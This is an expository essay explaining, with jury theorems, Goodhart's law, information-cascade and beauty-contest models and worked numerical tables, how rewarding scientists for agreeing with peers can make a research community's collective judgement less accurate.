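# Rewarding scientists for agreement: how it can make a research community less accurate

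## Why agreement is taken as a sign of truth

Most people cannot check a scientific result for themselves, so they rely on whether the scientists who work on it agree. Scientists do the same with results outside their own specialty. This is sensible when the evidence has led each expert to the same answer, but less sensible when the experts also gain something by agreeing. A reward for agreement is anything a person gains (money, a job, a publication, approval) by saying or doing what peers say or do, whether or not it is correct. Where such rewards are strong, agreement in a research community can grow while becoming weaker evidence of truth, and the community's joint answer can be less accurate than its members' own evidence would allow.

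Suppose a journal asks a young researcher to referee a paper that confirms a well-known result. She tried a similar experiment two years ago and it failed, and she privately thinks the result is wrong. But the editor built a career on that result, as did two members of the committee that will soon consider her for a post. She recommends publication and leaves her own experiment unpublished, and the editor counts one more expert in favour. Her report would have been the same whether the result was true or false, so it isn't evidence either way.

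### Independent judges and copied ones

The case for trusting agreement rests on a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his two premises in modern form. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half (competence), and whether one member is right gives no clue to whether another is (independence). It follows that the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. Over many votes, the share of correct ones settles near each member's probability of being right, which is above one half.

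If eleven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority of them are right is about 75% (the sum of C(11,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, that chance passes 80% with 17 such judges. Passing 80% takes 71 judges if each is right 55% of the time, and 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time.

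If ten of the eleven judges instead copy the first, the panel is always unanimous, but it is right only 60% of the time, as often as one judge alone. An onlooker who assumes the votes are independent will be far too confident in the panel's answer. If the onlooker starts out thinking both answers equally likely, each independent vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so eleven votes for the same answer give odds of about 86 to 1. When ten of the votes are copies, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the same as for a six-to-five split among independent judges.

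Copying does most of its damage well before judges copy every time. In a classical model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, every other judge copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. For the panel of eleven, with judges who are right 60% of the time when they decide for themselves, the model gives the following results.

| Chance that each judge copies the first | Majority is right | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous panel is right |
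|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 1/4 | 68% | 2% | 94% |
| 1/2 | 62% | 8% | 85% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In every row, each judge is right 60% of the time, but the group's collective accuracy falls. Collective accuracy is how close the group's joint answer comes to the truth, so testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the decline.

Independence can also fail when nobody copies anybody. Judges who rely on the same witness, instrument or textbook tend to be wrong together, and adding more such judges does not cancel their shared errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which judges' errors are independent only given the circumstances they share. Under its premises, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability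 that the shared evidence points the right way. Such sharing is common in science. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that as researchers come to use the same data, methods and collaborators, they grow more certain of one another's findings while their confirmations grow less independent. Correlated errors in a field therefore do not by themselves show that the field rewards agreement, because such a reward is only one of several possible sources.

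### Goodhart's law

Rewarding agreement gives scientists a reason to copy one another. The general idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put it forward at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

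The better-known wording is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

Rewarding agreement means using how closely people's answers match as a proxy for truth. People who give out rewards usually cannot wait for the truth to emerge, but they can measure agreement immediately. They rarely set out to reward conformity. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of schemes in which peers assess one another, treats rewarding consensus as a natural design when participants share the same information. According to the survey, however, participants who expect the consensus to be biased then have a reason to bias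 their reports to match.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal, some more relevant to agreement than others.

The mildest kind is *regressional*. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores selects for luck as well as merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A funder that backs only the most widely supported claims has the same problem, because honest, independent judges will sometimes make the same mistake by chance. This happens even when nobody is rewarded for agreeing, and a reader who knows how accurate the judges are can allow for it.

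In the *extremal* variant, the proxy works over its ordinary range but fails at the top. Suppose that in one panel out of twenty everybody copies the first judge, while in the other nineteen all eleven judges are independent. Independent panels are hardly ever unanimous, so about 93% of unanimous panels will be copied ones, and a unanimous verdict will be right only about 63% of the time. A ten-to-one verdict, which only an independent panel can produce, will be right about 97% of the time. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a similar but more general result. If the gap between proxy and goal follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If very large gaps are common enough (the gap has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), then among the top scores a higher proxy goes with a worse outcome.

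*Causal* failures occur when the person in charge acts on the system in a way that breaks the link that made the proxy informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case is a teacher who raises students' grades by altering them, although the students have learned nothing more. In much the same way, a committee chair who sends a statement back until every member signs it increases agreement without necessarily making the statement more accurate.

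The closest fit to a reward for agreement is the *adversarial* variant, in which other people with their own goals cause the harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their notation, the incentive changes the agent's goal from G to G + M, where M is the measure that earns the reward. The agent then looks for a cause of M that the designer overlooked and acts on it. When the reward is for agreement, that cause is easy to find, because it is knowledge of what the others will say. This can happen even when everyone still cares about the truth. The referee in the example does, but she now also wants to agree with the others, and that decides what she writes. Readers cannot correct for this as they would for noise, because the judges' past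 accuracy doesn't show how many of them are now matching one another.

We need evidence to know how large the effect is in practice. A small reward for agreement may change nothing if scientists strongly want to be right.

### Four reasons why people converge

Economists call it herding when people converge on the same statement or action by following one another, whatever their reasons. Different reasons have different consequences and remedies.

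A referee with nothing to gain either way may learn that another journal rejected the paper he is reviewing, infer that its referee probably had good reasons, and rate the paper lower himself. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a case like this to introduce the information cascade, in which each person, trying only to be right, rationally ignores a private signal (evidence that the others do not see) and copies earlier choices. It distinguishes cascades from conformity driven by sanctions against deviants, by payoffs that rise when others do the same, or by a preference for conformity. These three count here as rewarded conformity, if avoiding a penalty and enjoying fitting in are treated as gains. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) similarly distinguishes investors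 who learn from others' trades from managers who follow the crowd to protect their reputations.

A cascade and conformity under sanctions can look identical from outside, but Bikhchandani and colleagues give one way to tell them apart. A little new public evidence can overturn a cascade, whereas conformity under sanctions withstands small shocks and grows stronger the longer it lasts.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for poor decisions by close-knit groups whose members value unanimity more than examining the alternatives. Groupthink overlaps with rewarded conformity because members who agree gain the group's approval. But in groupthink the error comes from what the group fails to examine, and members may sincerely believe their conclusion.

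Justified deference is different, and it is often the right thing to do. A chemist who accepts a statistician's judgement on a point of statistics is following someone more likely to be right. Duede and Evans point out that modern research depends on such trust, since no member of a large team can check everything that goes into a result. Deference can also make a group more accurate. If the panel of eleven contains one expert who is right 80% of the time and the other ten copy her, the panel is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a panel of eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. Deference does harm mainly when an onlooker counts the panel as eleven separate opinions. A reward for agreement gives people a reason to follow whoever is popular or powerful, whether or not that person is the best informed.

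### Belief, statement and action

"The field agrees" may mean that its members believe the same thing, say the same thing, or act alike. The young referee believed one thing and wrote another. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to state views in public that they do not hold in private. In her own laboratory, the referee might quietly drop the topic, or she might plan her next experiment as though the result were sound because that is the experiment she can get money for.

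How much a community loses depends on whether the reward has changed what scientists report, what they believe, or which experiments they run. If they misreport only in public, they still have their private evidence, and a secret ballot might recover it. A ballot won't help once they have convinced themselves of the popular view. The loss is probably worst when the reward determines which experiments they run, because the evidence that could have corrected the mistake is never collected.

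A gap between belief and statement does not prove that anyone is paying for agreement, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who wants only a correct verdict and believes the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant innocent, which makes innocence likelier than she had thought, and so she votes to acquit. She has voted against her own belief for the sake of the truth. (If all nine reason this way they acquit a defendant whom every one of them thinks guilty, though the reasoning undermines itself, because it assumes that the others vote sincerely.)

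### Where science might reward agreement

Scientists could be rewarded for agreement at several points in their careers. A hiring committee may prefer a candidate whose results fit its members' own. Referees may take a conflict with an accepted finding as a sign of error, and authors who expect this may not report the conflict. A paper that builds on a widely shared framework has more potential readers who could cite it. Colleagues' approval can also be a reward, and Duede and Evans expect shared beliefs to receive more of it as scientists come to depend on one another's work.

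The National Science Foundation, an American public funder, planned a pilot scheme that would reward grant reviewers for agreeing with one another. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) describes the scheme, in which applicants would review one another's proposals. Each would rank seven proposals from a group of 25 to 40, in the order they expected the group to rank them. If the ranking matched the group's perfectly, the applicant's own proposal could rise by up to two places. The bonus was meant to make reviewers take care, and Naghizadeh and Liu found that it discouraged applicants from reversing their rankings to pull down strong rivals. But they also call the scheme a Keynesian beauty contest, which judges win by guessing what the other judges will pick. A reviewer who admires a risky proposal but expects the others not to has a reason to rank it low.

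Science also rewards disagreement. Journals prefer new discoveries to confirmations, as Duede and Evans note, and a researcher who overturns an accepted result may become famous for it. A given field could therefore reward either agreement or disagreement on balance.

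## How people paid only to be right still herd

A research community can settle on a wrong answer even when nobody in it gains by agreeing. The proper baseline for measuring the harm of rewarding agreement is therefore a group whose members are rewarded only for right answers, not an ideal group that uses all its evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently worked out how a group rewarded only for being right behaves, and reached much the same conclusion.

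### A cascade, step by step

Suppose 101 laboratories each choose between two methods, A and B. At the start, each method is equally likely to be the better one. Every laboratory has run one private trial, which points to the better method two times in three. The laboratories choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not how their trials came out. A laboratory earns a fixed sum if it picks the better method. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

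The first laboratory has only its own trial to go on, so the others can infer that trial's result from its choice. If the second laboratory's trial agrees with the first, it makes the same choice. If the two trials disagree, they cancel out, and the second laboratory breaks the tie by following its own. Either way, the others can infer its result too.

If the first two laboratories both chose A, the third starts from odds of 4 to 1 on A, because each trial in favour of A doubles the odds (2/3 divided by 1/3). If its own trial favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and A is still the better bet. The third laboratory will therefore choose A whatever its trial showed, and the fourth can learn nothing from that choice. The fourth faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and also chooses A, as does every laboratory after it. This is an information cascade. If the first two had chosen differently, their trials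 would have cancelled out and the third laboratory would have been in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one method leads by two choices.

If the laboratories are taken in successive pairs, the cascade starts with the first pair that agrees. Both trials in a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree therefore picks the better method four times in five, and the cascade is wrong one time in five. It starts after 3.6 choices on average, and about 98% of the time it has started by the tenth.

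If the laboratories pooled all 101 trials and went with the majority, they would be wrong about three times in 10,000. The cascade does roughly as well as pooling five trials, which gives the wrong answer 21% of the time. The rest of the evidence stays in the laboratories' files and affects nobody's choice.

Yet every laboratory is choosing sensibly. A laboratory that arrives late and copies is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if it relied on its own trial. The group as a whole still wastes almost all the information its members have.

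Banerjee gives a starker case, in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A (51% to 49%). Ninety-nine people have private signals that favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so she follows general opinion and goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

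The 80% figure depends on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they toss a coin, an early agreement may be partly luck, and the formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives only a 71% chance of a correct cascade. The same review describes how overconfidence can help. A person who slightly overrates her own evidence follows it when she ought to be indifferent, so her choice reveals it to everyone who chooses after her.

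### Nobody pays for the information in a choice

A choice that reflects private evidence helps everyone who chooses later, but the person who makes it earns nothing for that help. Banerjee calls this the "herd externality". People in his model keep the whole return on their own choices, so distorted rewards for being right don't cause the herding.

In the laboratory example, suppose the first two laboratories agree and the third always follows its own trial, and everyone knows it does. The third laboratory will be right 67% of the time instead of 80%. But later laboratories can now infer its trial result from its choice, and those well behind it will be right about 85% of the time instead of 80%. On average, the third laboratory loses 0.13 right answers, while the 98 laboratories after it gain about five in total. A laboratory paid only for its own right answers will therefore copy the first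 two instead.

Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Everyone might agree to this beforehand if they did not yet know their places in the queue. If the first 15 laboratories chose independently, each would be right 67% of the time, but later laboratories that saw all 15 choices would be right about 93% of the time.

The order in which laboratories choose also matters. If the first laboratory's trial is even slightly more reliable than the others', the second will defer to it when their trials conflict, and so will all the others. The whole group then relies on one trial, and the group's accuracy drops from 80% to about 67%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a first chooser a fashion leader. In their 2021 review, they note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the most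 respected members from swaying the rest.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to science. First, laboratories see each other's choices but not their trial results. If they could see the results too, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the better method. Second, each laboratory can only choose a method, not say how confident it is. If it could, it would usually report a little less confidence when its own trial disagreed, and the next laboratory could learn from that. Scientists do publish data and state their uncertainty, so the model probably fits best where they see only a verdict, such as a rejection by another journal or a colleague's decision to drop a topic. Economists have also produced cascades in experiments with volunteers who earned money for correct guesses.

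### Why a cascade breaks easily

Once a cascade has started, the evidence behind it stops growing. The odds on A are 4 to 1 after two laboratories have chosen it, and still 4 to 1 after two thousand have. If someone then publishes a trial that favours B and is no more reliable than the private ones, the odds on A fall to 2 to 1. The next laboratory whose own trial favours B then has even odds and follows its own result, so choices carry information again. If the group had settled on the wrong method, the published result gives it a 53% chance of ending up on the right one. If the group had settled on the right method, a misleading result has only about a 7% chance of moving it to the wrong one.

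The same review points out, however, that public evidence can do harm if it arrives too early. If a published trial is slightly more reliable than the private ones and appears before any laboratory has chosen, it has the same effect as a fashion leader. Every laboratory follows it, and none ever reveals its own evidence.

Rewarding conformity can keep a cascade going despite new evidence. Suppose that, once the cascade is under way, a laboratory earns 1 for picking the better method and a further 1/2 for siding with the majority. If q is the chance that the majority is right, conforming earns q + 1/2 on average and dissenting earns 1 − q, so dissenting earns more only if q is below 1/4. If the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the majority, it now takes three published trials against the majority, as well as the laboratory's own, before a laboratory dissents. If siding with the majority earns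 as much as being right, no amount of evidence will make dissenting earn more.

Rewarded conformity isn't always so stable. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged in 1992 that sanctions can also produce sudden shifts if people already happen to be close to the point at which they would switch. But a cascade itself brings people close to that point, because each person starts copying as soon as the balance of evidence is just strong enough to justify it.

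### Paying people to be right when others are wrong

In a cascade, people have evidence but fail to use it. Paying for accuracy can also affect which evidence they look for. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modelled a large population that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether national income will grow faster than its trend. The outcome depends on many independent factors, some more important than others. Each person can watch only one factor and votes for the outcome it indicates. The majority vote is the group's prediction. People who earn little switch to the factors watched by people who earn more.

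Mann and Helbing compared three ways of paying for a correct vote. The table gives the results for 10,000 factors.

| Reward | Who earns it | Which factors people end up watching | How often the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everyone who votes correctly | Almost everyone watches the most important one | Little better than chance |
| Market | Correct voters share a fixed pot | Only the most important tenth | About 65% |
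| Minority | Correct voters, when fewer than half are correct | All of them, in proportion to importance | Nearly 100% |

Under the fixed reward, the most important factor is always the best one to watch, however many people already watch it. Everyone moves to it, and the group then knows only what that factor shows. The market reward is like a betting market, where a right answer earns more if few others have it. This spreads people out, but not far enough, because watching a minor factor makes a person right barely more often than a coin toss would, and the larger share of the pot does not make up for that. With so many factors, the group would do better if people spread themselves evenly over all of them. It would then be right about 80% of the time.

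The minority reward works because people can earn it only when the group is wrong. If too few people watch a factor, the group will tend to be wrong when that factor points against the majority, and those who watch it will then be right and earn the reward. Others copy them until enough people watch the factor. Once the number of people watching each factor is exactly proportional to its importance, the group is always right, so nobody is ever in a correct minority or has a reason to switch factors.

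That last step is awkward because a group that worked perfectly would pay its members nothing. A more serious problem is that people in the model always vote the way their factor points. A real scientist who earned money only for being right against the majority would have a reason to oppose it even when she thought it was right, since agreeing would never earn her anything. The result also depends on the population being large relative to the number of factors. Mann and Helbing's proof that the ideal spread is stable does not cover every kind of disturbance, though their simulations reached that spread from different starting points.

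### Paying people who improve the group's answer

Another approach is to pay people for the difference they make to the group's prediction. In *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence* (2025), Guocheng Wang, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin compared rewards for experts, niche experts and "reformers", who move the group's prediction towards the truth. A follow-up, *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026), restates the model. As in Mann and Helbing's model, each person watches one factor and copies others who earn more. But people also choose how strongly to respond to their factor, and the group's prediction is the average of their opinions.

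Paying people for personal accuracy drives everyone to the single most predictive factor, as the fixed reward does in Mann and Helbing's model. The reward for reformers instead multiplies a person's opinion by the group's error. It equals Y_A × (Y − Ŷ), where Y_A is the person's opinion, Y the true value and Ŷ the group's prediction. People who gave higher figures therefore earn more if the group's figure was too low and less if it was too high. This reward makes the group's prediction almost perfectly accurate, provided that the outcome is a weighted sum of the factors.

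A group's average can be inaccurate even when each member reports the most accurate estimate she can. Suppose the true value is X + Z, where X and Z are independent and have equal variance and mean zero. Half the group sees only X and the other half sees only Z. Those who see X report X, because their best guess for Z is zero. The others likewise report Z, so the group's average is (X + Z)/2, half the true value. For the average to be right, people would have to report 2X and 2Z, which would double each person's mean squared error.

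An expert's reward would not encourage anyone to make the stronger reports. Paying niche experts more for accuracy about whichever quantity fewer people watch would keep people watching both X and Z, but they would still report the unchanged values of X and Z. The reward for reformers does encourage the stronger reports, because those reports earn more as long as the average falls short. An organiser who knew how the problem was built could double the average instead, so the reward is useful when nobody knows how it was built.

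Wang and colleagues also prove that the scheme cannot solve some problems. Suppose a treatment helps patients who have exactly one of two traits, and each trait occurs in half of all patients. Knowing about one trait doesn't help predict whether the treatment will work. A single vote among people who each respond to one factor cannot solve problems of this kind, whatever the reward. They can be solved if people vote in groups and the groups' verdicts are then counted, but people must earn a reward only when their own opinion could have tipped their group's verdict. With about 10,000 people in 101 groups, this arrangement was right 92% to 97% of the time on four test problems with two factors each. Harder problems needed more layers of voting, and each layer makes rewards rarer and learning slower. Wang and colleagues add that real institutions may misjudge whose opinion was decisive.

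A simpler scheme pays only the best predictor. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* models researchers who choose between a safe set of assumptions, which scores 1 or 7 for accuracy with equal chance, and a risky set, which scores 0 or 20 with equal chance. A researcher earns the score only if nobody else does better. All of them end up choosing the risky set, and the more researchers there are, the more likely it is that at least one scores 20. With five researchers whose results are independent, this happens about 97% of the time. But the risky set also has the higher average score (10 against 4), so researchers who were paid their own scores and ignored one another would choose it too. Science's priority rule similarly gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first.

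Each of these schemes needs someone to establish the right answer soon enough to pay people for it. Mann and Helbing exclude questions whose answers never become known. In Wang and colleagues' model, people make many predictions and learn how each turned out before they change what they do. A weather forecaster builds such a record within months, but a scientist who spends ten years testing one theory may have only one result, and her colleagues may still disagree about what it means.

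## What changes when people are paid to match each other

When nobody can establish the right answer soon enough to pay people for it, an organiser can still pay them for agreeing. The standard model of this comes from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), which is about financial markets and central banks. The model builds on the Keynesian beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the most popular faces. In Morris and Shin's version, people also want to be right, as most scientists presumably do.

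### The matching model

Suppose a very large number of laboratories estimate the same physical quantity, whose true value is θ. They all see a published value y, which is a public signal because each laboratory also knows that the others see it. Each laboratory has its own measurement x, which the others do not see. The errors in all these signals are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. It is A for the published value and B for each private measurement.

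Each laboratory announces a number a and pays the penalty

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − ā)²,

where ā is the average of all the announcements and r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching. Elzayn and Schutzman (2019), in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, use this form. Morris and Shin's own penalty looks slightly different but leads to the same choices. A laboratory does best by announcing

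a = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of ā).

Its estimate of θ is (Ay + Bx)/(A + B), which weights each signal by its precision. Its estimate of ā depends on what the others do. Suppose they all put weight k on their own measurements and 1 − k on the published value. The measurement errors cancel in a large group, so ā = kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the formula for a, the laboratory should put a weight of (1 − r + rk) × B/(A + B) on its own measurement. In equilibrium, where no laboratory can gain by changing its weights, this must equal k. Solving for k gives B(1 − r)/(A + B(1 − r)), which leaves the published value with a weight of

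A/(A + B(1 − r)).

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium. The laboratories behave as if their own measurements had precision B(1 − r) instead of B. The table shows the results when A = B = 1.

| Weight on matching (r) | Weight on published value | Squared error of the average | Variance of announcements | Squared error of a typical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
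| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.83 |

As r rises, the laboratories agree more closely, but their average becomes less accurate, and it loses more accuracy than the individual laboratories do. At r = 0, the average has half the squared error of a typical laboratory, but at r = 0.9 averaging removes almost none of the error, because nearly all of it comes from the published value that every laboratory has copied.

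To see why laboratories give the published value so much weight, suppose it is 100 and one laboratory has measured 110. Its best estimate of the truth is 105. It expects the other laboratories to have measured 105 on average and to have adjusted their estimates halfway towards 100, so it expects their average estimate to be 102.5. It expects those laboratories to expect an average estimate of 101.25. Each further round of predicting what others expect gives a number closer to 100. The laboratory therefore announces 103.3 if r is 0.5 and 100.9 if r is 0.9.

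An r of 0.9 is extreme, since it makes matching count nine times as much as being right, but the effect has the same direction at lower values. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, also find in a wider class of models that people respond more strongly to public information when they gain by acting alike. The distortion is slightly weaker in small groups, because each laboratory's own number is part of the average it is trying to match. With ten laboratories and r = 0.9, Elzayn and Schutzman's formula gives the published value a weight of 0.89 instead of 0.91.

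The reward for matching wastes evidence that is scattered among the members. It does no harm if everyone already knows the truth, because then they all announce it, or if nobody has private evidence, because then everyone would announce the published value anyway.

Even without the reward, the average has a squared error of 0.25, although the measurements together would give the true value exactly. Each laboratory sensibly gives the published value some weight, so they all share part of its error. Only the rise above 0.25 comes from rewarding agreement.

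### Whether an outsider can correct the average

An observer who knew r, A, B and the published value y could fully correct the distortion in the average, ā. If w is the weight on the published value, then ā = wy + (1 − w)θ, so θ = (ā − wy)/(1 − w). This is possible because the reward reduces the contribution of private evidence to the average but doesn't eliminate it.

This correction divides by 1 − w, which multiplies any noise in the recorded average by 2 when r = 0, by 3 when r = 0.5 and by 11 when r = 0.9. If rounding or a few missing reports give the recorded average a standard error of 0.1, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.1 at r = 0.9, which is larger than the published value's standard error of 1.

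The observer also has to know r, which measures how much people care about matching. If r is 0.9 and the observer believes it is 0.8, the corrected figure keeps 45% of the published value's error. The observer can't work out r from the spread of the announcements without knowing how precise the private measurements are. At r = 0.9, the variance of the announcements is 1/121. Laboratories that cared only about the truth would agree just as closely if their private measurements were 119 times as precise, and their average would then be almost exactly right. An observer who took the close agreement as a sign of such precise measurements would therefore trust the average far too much.

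### The dispute over public information

Morris and Shin's article became known for a different claim, that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off. They measured welfare by the squared error of a typical person. Matching doesn't affect this measure because one person's gain from it is another's loss.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this harm is rare in Morris and Shin's own model. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if r is above 1/2 and the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely, because central banks put far more work into their data than any single trader does. If the two signals are equally precise, people do better with the public signal than without it. In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions,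 but noted that when matching matters a great deal, a public signal may have to be quite precise to be better than none. By their formula, at r = 0.9 it must be at least 0.8 times as precise as a private one.

Svensson's argument is about whether to publish better information. He keeps the same equilibrium weights, under which a higher r increases the error of both the average across laboratories and the typical laboratory, whatever A and B are. For science, his result is a good reason not to blame the published value itself, which usually rests on more data than one laboratory's measurement. Withholding it would probably leave most laboratories less accurate.

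The answer changes somewhat if the accuracy of the group's average matters more than that of the typical member. Morris and Shin pointed out that a large group's average is more accurate when members rely mainly on their private signals, because the errors in those signals cancel. A more precise published value therefore makes the average less accurate whenever A is below B(1 − r). With r = 0.5 and B = 1, raising A from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the squared error of the average from 0.28 to 0.50, because the laboratories increase their weight on the published value faster than its typical error shrinks.

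All these figures assume independent errors. Morris, Shin and Tong worked through a two-person case in which a flawed conventional wisdom affects both the private signals and one of the two sources behind the public signal. With r = 0.5, using both sources halved the public signal's error variance compared with leaving out the flawed one, but it raised people's squared error from 0.35 to 0.39. Svensson thought it more realistic to assume that the flaw was half as strong in the public source, and in that case using both sources was better.

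### Collecting less evidence

So far the laboratories' measurements have been free. Morris and Shin note that people who use private evidence less have less reason to pay for it. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives a formula for the size of this effect. If each unit of precision costs c, each laboratory in the matching model buys precision of 1/√c − A/(1 − r), or none if that is negative.

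When A = 1 and c = 1/4, laboratories that care only about the truth choose a precision of 1 (the first row of the table). Laboratories choose 0.67 at r = 0.25 and 0 at r = 0.5. In the last case, every laboratory announces the published value, and the squared error of the average is 1 instead of the 0.44 in the table.

Part of that decline comes from the fact that a higher r also reduces the penalty for being wrong. If the organiser instead keeps the full penalty for being wrong and adds one for failing to match, the laboratories still buy 0.83 when the two penalties count equally. They stop buying evidence once matching counts three times as much as being right. Rewarding agreement may therefore do less damage if the community keeps a strong, separate reward for accuracy.

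In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), Ui models people who choose exactly what to learn, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty they remove. In the model, more public information reduces the total information each person holds, but only if people gain by matching each other. Otherwise, they cut back their private learning by as much as the public information adds.

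People may also study the wrong things. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd on the Street*, argue that traders who plan to sell soon may all study the same information, even if it has nothing to do with an asset's real value, because each profits from the information only if others act on it too.

### Matching in order to look competent

A scientist may match her colleagues even if nobody pays her directly to, because agreement makes her look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* how managers who worry about their reputations can rationally imitate one another and ignore their private information. The key assumption is that able people see parts of the same truth while less able people see unrelated noise, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

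Suppose Ana and then Ben report whether a drug works. The drug is as likely to work as not. Each scientist has an even chance of being talented, and neither they nor their employer knows who is. A talented scientist's evidence is right 80% of the time, and two talented scientists always get the same evidence. An untalented scientist's evidence is a coin toss. Everyone later learns whether the drug works. If the employer assumes that both reported what their evidence showed, the chance that Ben is talented is then as follows.

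| | Ana was right | Ana was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Ben's reputation suffers little if he and Ana are both wrong, because the same evidence can mislead two talented people, but being wrong alone is disastrous for it. If Ben's evidence contradicts Ana's report, he thinks each of them is equally likely to be right. Dissenting would leave his reputation at 33% on average, while agreeing would leave it at 56% with an employer who trusts his report. An employer who expects him to agree regardless of his evidence would learn nothing from his agreement and leave his reputation at 50%, which is better than 33%. Even if Ben had further evidence that did not depend on talent, he would have to be about 88% sure that Ana was wrong before dissent was worth the risk with the trusting employer.

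Now suppose that talented scientists' evidence is independent. Ben's reputation becomes 62% if he is right and 29% if he is wrong, whatever Ana said, so he should give the answer he thinks more likely, as in the previous section's cascades. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding would disappear in this case. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only when the starting odds have an exact value, which is even odds in this example. If the drug were slightly more likely to work than not at the start, and Ana had reported that it worked, Ben would agree with her whatever his own evidence showed.

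In the simplest case, a scientist who wants to look competent behaves the same way as one who wants to be right, so much reputational herding needs no reward for agreement. Reputation adds a separate reward for matching others when good scientists tend to make the same mistakes, as seems plausible in a field where the best people share training and methods. Concern for reputation can also waste information even when the evidence is independent, as in an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen where evidence can be inconclusive.

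In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) later consider a model without colleagues, in which a forecaster wants to seem well informed. The laboratory that measured 110 when the accepted value was 100 would honestly forecast 105, and an audience that expects honesty would infer the measurement of 110. But the laboratory expects the truth to turn out near 105, so it would rather have people think it had measured 105. It therefore forecasts 102.5, the honest forecast for a measurement of 105.

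This shading cannot last once the audience expects it. In equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased towards the accepted value, but they become less precise. Unlike in the matching model, even an observer who understands the incentives cannot fully recover the forecaster's private information. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found, as it predicts, that reports were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

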